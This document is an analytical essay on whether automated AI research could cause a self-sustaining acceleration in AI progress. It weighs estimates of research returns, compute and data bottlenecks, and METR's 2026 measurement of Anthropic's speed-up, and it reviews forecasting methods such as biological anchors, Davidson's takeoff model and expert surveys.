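If the return to research is 2 instead of 1, the threshold halves to 7.7%. The same fourfold uplift is then enough, and the product rises to 1.13. A return of 2 is plausible because the return depends on the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and published estimates of that gain differ widely.

| Efficiency gain per year | Return, if research effort triples | Needed per ECI point | Is 8.7% enough? |
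| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15.4% | No |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9.4% | Not quite |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7.3% | Yes |

The table holds the growth rate of research effort fixed, which may be wrong. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If efficiency grew tenfold a year because research effort also grew tenfold a year, the return would still be 1. Cunningham and colleagues kept the threefold figure for effort because they didn't know how much laboratories spend on each input, and because their efficiency estimate dates from 2024.

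They also call the fourfold uplift very likely an overestimate. Even if it is right, it applies only to people's work, which is one part of research. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making staff four times as productive multiplies total effort by only about 1.6, or about 3% per ECI point. The return would then have to exceed 5 to sustain an acceleration. So a return of 2 changes the conclusion only if one also accepts a generous estimate of the uplift.

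An average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. As an invented example, suppose the uplift went from nothing to 1.5 times over the first ten points, then to 4 times over the last six. It would have grown by 4% a point at first and by 16% a point later, which is just above the threshold. Cunningham and his co-authors think the response has been increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

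A different check depends on the share of a laboratory's research spending that goes on running AI. Older estimates suggest that one ECI point has the same effect as running 15–30% more copies of a model. Multiplying that figure by the share gives the effect on total research effort. If the figure is 30%, a laboratory would have to spend just over half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold, and if it is 15%, even the whole budget would fall slightly short. Laboratories don't publish the share, so outsiders can't finish the calculation.

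I would put more weight on the direction of these results than on any one number.

 The loop probably falls short of the threshold at present, and it is getting stronger.

### When AI does all the research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson instead assume that AI has already taken over the research. Doubling efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. The last two quantities in the product multiply to 1, so progress keeps accelerating if the return to research alone is above 1.

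Several researchers have estimated this return by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. Tadepalli (2026) adds an estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and lists it alongside earlier ones from Eth and Davidson (who give a range), Davidson and Houlden (2025), Erdil and colleagues (2024), and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
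| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | not given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Small differences in the return matter a lot when it is close to 1. If AI researchers don't duplicate each other's work, the chess estimate of 0.83 gives a total elasticity of 0.8, and the second vision estimate of 1.25 gives 1.2. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings would take about 81 months with the chess estimate and about 23 with the second vision estimate.

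Most of the central values are above 1, but they support an acceleration less strongly than it seems, because the laboratories were getting more chips as well as more staff during the years measured. Tadepalli's figure, for example, comes from dividing efficiency growth of about 2.5 times a year by staff growth of about 2.4 times. If some of the efficiency growth came from having more chips for experiments, researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have achieved less.

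Ord also objects to the name, because a model in which only efficiency improves describes a "labour explosion". The chips run more and more AI researchers, but the researchers don't become more intelligent. He treats this as a lower bound, since those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### Chips for experiments

Most ideas for improving a model fail, and finding the ones that work takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models. If AI multiplies the number of researchers by ten while the number of chips stays the same, the new researchers may spend much of their time waiting for computing power.

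How much extra labour would speed up AI research depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. If every idea needs a fixed amount of thinking and a fixed amount of experimentation, ten times the labour adds nothing once all the chips are in use. If labour and chips each account for half of research effort and can partly replace each other, ten times the labour raises effort about 3.2 times. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily one replaces the other, using changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

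One reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they pick more promising ideas and test them on smaller models. Another is that more efficient algorithms let each experiment use less computing power. The second reply holds for experiments on a model of a given ability, but not for those that have to be as large as the biggest training run, since a fixed stock of chips can do only a fixed number of those. Laboratories could learn more by giving randomly chosen teams extra staff or extra chips or, at less expense, by asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff or twice the chips.

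The number of chips can also grow. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and more chips help produce better AI. Cunningham's group shows that the strengths of this economic loop and the research loop add together, so AI progress could keep accelerating even if neither loop was strong enough alone. But new factories and power stations take years to build, so an acceleration that depended on them would be much slower than one driven by software.

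### Data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. On this view, developers have gained a lot by filtering out bad text and collecting better examples and practice tasks. Cunningham and colleagues accept that filtering probably gives a one-time gain, because a company can remove the same bad text only once.

Practice tasks are more promising. AI can write programming problems along with tests that check the answers, and more capable AI can write harder ones. An earlier study of language models by Ho and colleagues also found that most algorithmic progress let models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less serious. Neither point helps much when the data has to come from the real world, as with reliable records of how patients respond to a new drug.

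### Retraining and the length of each loop

A better training method helps with research only after someone has trained a model with it, and training a leading model can take months. Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the generation time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who ran on the chips they improved, so that each doubling of speed took half as long as the last and infinitely many doublings fitted into four years. Ord proves that such growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every loop takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many loops can happen before any given date, so ability stays finite however much each loop adds.

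The Jones model treats improvement as continuous, so it leaves out any minimum time per loop. Suppose the total elasticity is 1.2, the first doubling takes four months and each loop produces one doubling, but no loop can take less than two months. The minimum has little effect on the first ten doublings, which take about 25 months instead of 23, but twenty doublings take about 45 months instead of 29.

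Better algorithms can shorten training too. If efficiency triples, a three-month training run can reach the same ability in one month. The developer could instead keep the run at three months and get a more capable model, but it can't get the full benefit of both. Some improvements, such as better software around a model, need no retraining, and an AI could rewrite that software in seconds. Ord expects gains of that kind to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

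He thinks growth could plausibly speed up as machines take over the loop, then settle at a new, much faster exponential rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off near some limit. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would therefore be a sign of acceleration, but not that ability was heading for infinity. This is a good objection to forecasts that extend an accelerating curve to a vertical line. It doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense, because exponential growth with a very short doubling time could still fit years of progress into months.

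### Gains that depend on scale

Some algorithms help only in large models. In a 2025 study, Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the compute used by leading models. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6, or 9% a year.

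Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which ability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and compute. Suppose compute stays at 100. Raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing, because there is too little compute to make use of it. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could reach the same kind of limit even if they kept finding excellent algorithms.

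It would also undermine the calibration. The value of 6.5 comes from models that used more compute, so it applies to better algorithms only if they are interchangeable with more compute. If Tadepalli had used only the gains that don't depend on scale, his return would have been about 0.1 instead of 1.07.

The reply is that developers found algorithms for large models because they expected to train large models. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have a reason to look for methods that work well at the present size, as academic groups with small budgets already do. That seems right, but nobody knows how many such methods there are. We can't infer this from the historical growth rate, because it was measured while compute kept growing.

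### Easy gains used up first

Cunningham and Shetty compare AI research to picking apples. A given model can reach the low fruit very cheaply, but after that, more effort brings almost nothing. A METR experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model fits this pattern. People who had worked on the same problem suggested that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. An AI agent found its first improvements for much less, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The result comes from a single run, so it shows that the pattern can occur but is weak evidence of how often it does.

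A more capable model can solve harder problems, so this pattern is compatible with steady progress if each new model arrives soon enough and can solve enough problems that the last one couldn't. But the pattern also means that running a thousand times as many copies of the same model may contribute much less than the Jones model implies.

Gains can also run out when AI can improve only part of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 to 55. Making it a thousand times as efficient cuts the total to just over 50, and no further improvement can bring it below 50. Efficiency accelerates for a while and then stalls, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with tasks where a computer can easily check the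 result, such as making a finished model run faster.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

The Jones model treats research effort as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

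He divides research into many tasks instead. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work each chip can do. Both have to improve fast enough for research to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people delay everything else. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread across more tasks, so the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

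How much the remaining human tasks limit research depends on how far extra work on one task can make up for less work on another. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and has unlimited chips. If every task is needed in fixed proportion, research effort can rise at most tenfold. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about substitution, the limit is about 370-fold. Nobody has measured how well tasks substitute for each other in AI research, and he uses a value from broader economic models.

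He estimates capability growth from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. To work out how much remains, he uses the lengths of METR's own tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. After removing the growth due to extra compute, he gets a capability return of 3.45, far above the threshold of 1. The efficiency return is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

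Because the inputs are so uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns against reading that figure as a probability, because it reflects his choice of ranges and how widely published estimates differ. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency was the lower return in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

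That conclusion depends on measuring a task's difficulty by its length. Deciding which of two expensive experiments to run might take a good researcher ten minutes, but an AI with a time horizon of 27 hours could still be bad at it. If judgment improves much more slowly than time horizons, capability could be the bottleneck after all. The model also omits the chips needed for experiments. It assumes people always do some of the tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research. There, the limit set by people would disappear, and the estimates of the return to research would matter most.

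### Acceleration in narrow fields only

The feedback loop only requires AI to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that affect the wider economy. The narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones, because a computer can check whether a program runs faster or a model trains with less compute. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect mathematics and software to benefit along with AI research.

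Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles faster and faster, and each doubling adds the same amount to a model's score for writing efficient code. Suppose also that on a broader measure, such as running a hospital ward, the first doubling adds 4 points, the next 2 and the next 1, because the model lacks the data to learn more. If the gains keep halving, the total gain on the broader measure will never exceed 8 points, however fast efficiency grows.

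The choice of measure can also make a narrow gain look unlimited. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes, that time becomes infinite, while its success rate rises only to 100%. METR's time horizon behaves in much the same way, so an infinite horizon would mean only that a model never failed at the kinds of task METR tests.

Narrow progress may lead to broader progress. An AI searching only for higher benchmark scores might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use them. Either would help in fields where data are scarce, including hospital care.

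## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

Whether AI research can accelerate itself depends on how much AI already helps researchers. The fourfold figure for this in the earlier calculation came from Anthropic's own staff. Uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up people's work, depends on which work you measure. Suppose a researcher spends a working day writing code for an experiment that then runs for four days. With AI, the code takes an hour. Coding is eight times as fast, but the results still take a little over four days instead of five, so the whole experiment is only about 1.2 times as fast. Even then, the company's models don't improve any sooner if the experiment was a bad idea.

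There are three main ways to measure this speedup. In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign who may use which AI, so they can show that AI caused a difference, but only on tasks short enough to time. Surveys and usage data cover ordinary work, but they record what people believe or how much they use AI, not how much sooner the research gets done. The overall pace of progress reflects everything that affects research, including slow experiments and bad ideas, but it can also rise because a company hired more people or bought more chips.

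### Trials with and without AI

In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on open-source software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

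METR had trouble repeating the trial with newer tools, and Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes its explanation. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. If half of all developers work twice as fast with AI and the rest gain nothing, but only those who gain nothing will agree to work without it, a trial will find no effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

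A newer design avoids asking anyone to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study published in November, randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

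That is a large gain from replacing one model with another, but it leaves out how much Opus 4.6 already helps compared with no AI, which the pilot didn't measure. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast as they would be without AI. The task suits AI unusually well, since a computer can time the script and show at once whether a change helped.

### Surveys of staff

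People can be right that they work faster with AI and still overestimate what they gain. Someone who can now make ten charts in the time one used to take may still need only one for a report. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value by asking about each, with value meaning what the respondents, their teams or their managers would find valuable. The median answer was about 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value.

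Anthropic used a smaller staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR cited, among other reasons, the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and its own earlier research on how badly people answer such surveys.

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity uplift from Mythos Preview, but it wasn't clear what they meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, suggests a strict definition. A fourfold uplift would mean that the company would be just as happy to have no AI if every technical employee instead worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt doubted that the effect was anywhere near that large. His low-confidence guess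 was a factor of about 1.55.

By October the reported figure was even higher. In informal emoji polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and the 2025 trial makes it hard to treat it as anything more. Still, if the staff had actually gained no speed, their error would be far larger than the one made by the developers in that trial.

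### The companies' own figures

Usage data don't depend on people's impressions of their own speed. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from about 1% (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company's chart of automation goes back only to August 2025.

"Leads" is a level of automation between close supervision and full automation. Anthropic said Claude was already doing "large chunks of work under close human direction" on more than 90% of the company's research. The blogger claudenews (2026) objects in *Claude is doing more of Anthropic’s research than I expected* that the chunks could be code, analysis, literature reviews or internal documents. The objection is fair, because these differ greatly in how much they speed up research.

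A share of the work also doesn't translate directly into a speedup. If Claude took over 26% of a fixed amount of work and did it instantly, people would still have to do the other 74%, so the work would be finished about 1.35 times as fast. But the share could also reach 26% if people did the same work as before and Claude led 35 extra projects for every 100 of theirs. Those extra projects might be excellent or might be ones nobody had thought worth doing.

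OpenAI's figures have the same limitation. The share of its research compute that went to coding agents rose a hundredfold, so it must have started at 1% or less. That rise shows how quickly OpenAI adopted agents, but not what it gained from them. The agents' 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours is closer to a measure of output, but an average over tasks doesn't show how much sooner a better model appears because of them.

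Anthropic also estimated its overall speed-up in its August risk report, saying that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version of the report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

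The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, but a factor of 2 has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. The policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. The review also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

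### METR's study inside Anthropic

The most direct attempt to measure the overall pace is the study METR published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR sent a small team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, to Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the study. METR neither asked for nor received access to unreleased models for this study, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their scores.

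The main measurement uses Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

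At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic made almost two years of progress in one. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models or method. The third row depends largely on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. If the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than the main analysis assumes, solving a few more of them counts as more progress. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone don't rule out a speed-up of only 10%.

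METR suggests that the 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, which would exaggerate the change, or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Anthropic also had a rather slow period before late 2025, which could make its later progress look faster than it was.

The scores of unreleased models help show whether Mythos Preview was a single leap or part of a steeper trend, which the public record left unclear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that one could still argue for a single leap from the public models alone, but that the internal models don't fit that explanation. Including the newer models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR is more cautious and says only that the newer models make a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

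Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. This conclusion covers well-specified tasks, whose answers a computer or an expert can check. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) did have access to an early version of one of the newer models, Claude Mythos 5.2. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

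### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level and AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It was much less sure about the 80% figure, and it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

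Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed to the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a better objection. Training compute excludes the chips a company uses for experiments. If AI let Anthropic's researchers think of and write more experiments, the company had a strong reason to give them more chips to run them on. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

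software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research compute grew by the same factor as AI multiplied labour, labour would account for 55% of their combined effect on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half.

Whether to subtract those chips depends on the question. If the question is how much slower Anthropic would be without AI, the chips it bought because AI made them more useful arguably count as part of AI's contribution. They don't count if the question is whether AI progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, which is the case covered by the calculations of self-sustaining acceleration.

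Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes that compute growth has not accelerated and infers that extra labour alone roughly doubled progress. That would refute the strictest view of chips as a bottleneck, though he still thinks they could hold research back later. If Tadepalli is right about the experiments, Davidson's inference is much weaker. Anthropic could settle most of this disagreement by publishing how its research compute has grown.

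### What Anthropic redacted

Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it could say where Anthropic had removed something important. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to redact confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster.

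The missing material includes most of the support for the more important claims. It contains a wide range of other evidence that research has accelerated, and METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't see how METR looked for them. METR found none that would clearly stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

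Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. His agreement isn't independent confirmation. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

METR's judgment deserves some weight because it had no payment at stake. Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so its expectations probably didn't bias the result toward finding one. Greenblatt, another informed outsider, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. We can be fairly confident that Anthropic's models have been improving faster on checkable tasks. The factor of 2 is a reasonable central guess with a wide range around it. The 80% is an opinion that nobody else can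 check, though it comes from people who saw more than anyone else outside the company.

### Cotra's conversion from progress to labour

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted material. She argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast.

The first converts a speedup in overall progress into a speedup in algorithmic progress. On a logarithmic scale, the contributions of training compute and algorithms to effective compute add up. Suppose each used to contribute 0.5 units a year, half of the total. If the total doubles to 2 units a year while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to contribute 1.5 units, three times as much as before. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the earlier progress, they would have to improve only 2.5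 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

The second step uses the speedup in algorithmic progress to estimate the speedup in labour. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and chips matter equally, with the rate of algorithmic progress proportional to the square root of each. With no extra chips, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, so in this model AI must have sped up labour by a factor of about four to nine.

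The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which happens sooner when progress is faster. The number of human researchers is growing at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to hold progress at the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the uplift might have to be about tenfold, which she compares to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

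The second step squares its input, so a small change in the starting figure has a large effect on the result. The table assumes that algorithms accounted for half of the earlier progress, and it leaves out the third step.

| AI raises the overall pace to | Algorithms improve | Labour must be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times as fast | 3.2 times as fast |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times as fast | 5.8 times as fast |
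| 2 times | 3 times as fast | 9 times as fast |

If 1.4 is the right figure, or if some of the acceleration came from more chips for experiments, the required uplift is much closer to threefold than tenfold. Cotra calls the tenfold estimate very uncertain. She notes that it is surprisingly close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, but that figure came from an emoji poll, so it can't add much support to her rough calculation.

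### Kwa's argument about non-coding work

Thomas Kwa, also at METR, started from the other end, with what the researchers produce. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) asked how much more research this implies, given that a researcher also has to read, think, talk to colleagues and decide what to try. He used a standard economic formula:

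research output ∝ code^*a* × other work^(1 − *a*)

If researchers used to spend about half their time coding, *a* is 0.5. If AI doesn't help with the other half, eight times as much code raises research output by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

Non-coding work could limit the gain even more tightly. If every hour of coding needed a fixed amount of other work, instant coding would free up only half of a researcher's day, so research could at most double. Code output could then at most double too, since nobody would have a use for more, so Kwa takes the eightfold rise as evidence that the limit isn't that strict. When he varied how well extra code can substitute for other work, his estimate stayed close to 2.83 over a wide range, provided that researchers divide their time sensibly.

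Lines of code are a weak measure of output because AI may write more of them for the same work. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long, Kwa's central figure, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4 and the uplift to 2.1. Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on a draft, thought the code might be 1.5 times as long and about half of it nearly worthless, which would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of 1.6. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5.

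A fixed stock of chips further reduces the effect on overall research. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.83 then makes research only about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5.

Kwa's 2.5 and Cotra's ten are for different dates, which explains part of the gap. Code per person was 5.8 times its old level in the first quarter and 8 times in the second. If it kept growing at that rate, it would have reached about 15 times by the last quarter of the year. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of 3.9, close to the bottom of Cotra's range, without any discount for long-winded or useless code.

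To get from there to ten, AI would also have to multiply the researchers' non-coding output by more than six, and nobody has published evidence that it does. In April, Anthropic said that its acceleration was mostly in carrying out engineering work and much less in research judgment. Models have improved since then, and AI may now help a lot with reading results and planning experiments. An uplift of around four fits both calculations better than one of ten, and it would be enough to double the pace of research on Greenblatt's formula.

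## Building a forecast and scoring it

Measurements of how much AI speeds up research don't give a date for superintelligence. A forecaster has to turn them into one, and other people can check the result only if the forecaster has done five things:

1. Fix the milestone and how to judge whether it has arrived.
2. Choose the methods and write down the numbers that go into each.
3. Give probabilities for a range of dates.
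4. State the conditions, such as no deliberate slowdown.
5. Write down in advance which observations would move the dates.

The milestone itself can be hard to judge. Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), for example, depends on whether a company would rather keep its AI researchers or the best human team. No company is likely to face exactly that choice, so someone will have to guess what it would prefer. A forecast is easier to score if it also includes a measurement that people can repeat, such as METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models improve.

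The August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) show why a range is more useful than a single date. They are forecasts of when AI will reach Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
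| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The 10% dates are within five months of each other, while the 90% dates are 40 years apart. All three think coding automation could come very soon, and they disagree mainly about how long it might take if progress runs into trouble.

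These forecasts assume that developers go as fast as they technically can, which may turn out to be false. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Suppose SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if somebody does. With a 20% chance of a slowdown, the overall probability is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%.

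### Biological anchors

The best-known early attempt at a full forecast is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method had five steps:

1. Estimate the brain's computing speed. Carlsmith's central figure is 10¹⁵ operations a second.
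2. Use biology to estimate the compute needed for training. About 30 years of life last a billion seconds, so a brain does roughly 10²⁴ operations while a person grows up. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history did perhaps 10⁴¹. Other estimates start from a neural network about as powerful as a brain and calculate how much training it would need.
3. Give each of these "anchors" a weight, and combine them into one probability distribution.
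4. Project the largest affordable training run in each year from chip prices, spending and better algorithms.
5. For each year, find the probability that the affordable compute exceeds the required compute.

Cotra's median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

The lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 powers of ten apart, so the result depends heavily on the weight given to each anchor, which is a matter of judgment. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that machines use computing power so differently from brains and evolution that we can learn very little from the biological totals about what a machine needs. He pointed out that Moravec had used similar reasoning in the 1980s to predict human-level machines by about 2010.

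Cotra probably assumed too slow a rate of algorithmic progress. She assumed the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. Halving every 2.5 years gives about a fivefold gain in six years, whereas a threefold gain every year, one of the lower recent estimates, gives about 730-fold. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the recent estimates come from language models and Cotra was trying to predict progress towards a system that didn't exist. But she stated her inputs explicitly, so later readers could find this assumption and replace it.

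### Davidson's model of the takeoff

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy estimates how long it would take to go from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that can do all of them. The main input is the increase in effective compute needed to get from 20% to full automation. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000. In the model, AI that automates some tasks also helps to improve algorithms and chips, so the later part of the transition takes less time.

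If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 10,000-fold gap takes four years to close. If automation doubles the pace after the first hundredfold gain, the second hundredfold takes one year instead of two, and the total falls to three years. Davidson's median estimate was also about three years, with about a one-in-four chance of less than one year.

Nobody has measured the gap. If the speed-up still starts halfway, the simple calculation gives 4.5 years for a millionfold gap and 18 months for a hundredfold gap. The model also treats compute as the main obstacle, so progress may be slower than it predicts if the last tasks depend on data that only hospitals, factories or negotiations can supply.

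### Surveys of experts

Surveys need no model because they ask many researchers for their own dates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would become fully automatable. The median date was 2047 for the first question and 2116 for the second.

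These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Yet the respondents put the milestone for occupations 69 years later than the one for tasks. They gave the tasks milestone a 10% chance by 2027 and the occupations milestone a 10% chance only by 2037. Quoting either median without its question leaves out what may be the largest influence on the answer.

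The medians are also unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a similar survey a year earlier had put the first milestone at 2060. The review adds that researchers who are optimistic about their field may be more likely to take part.

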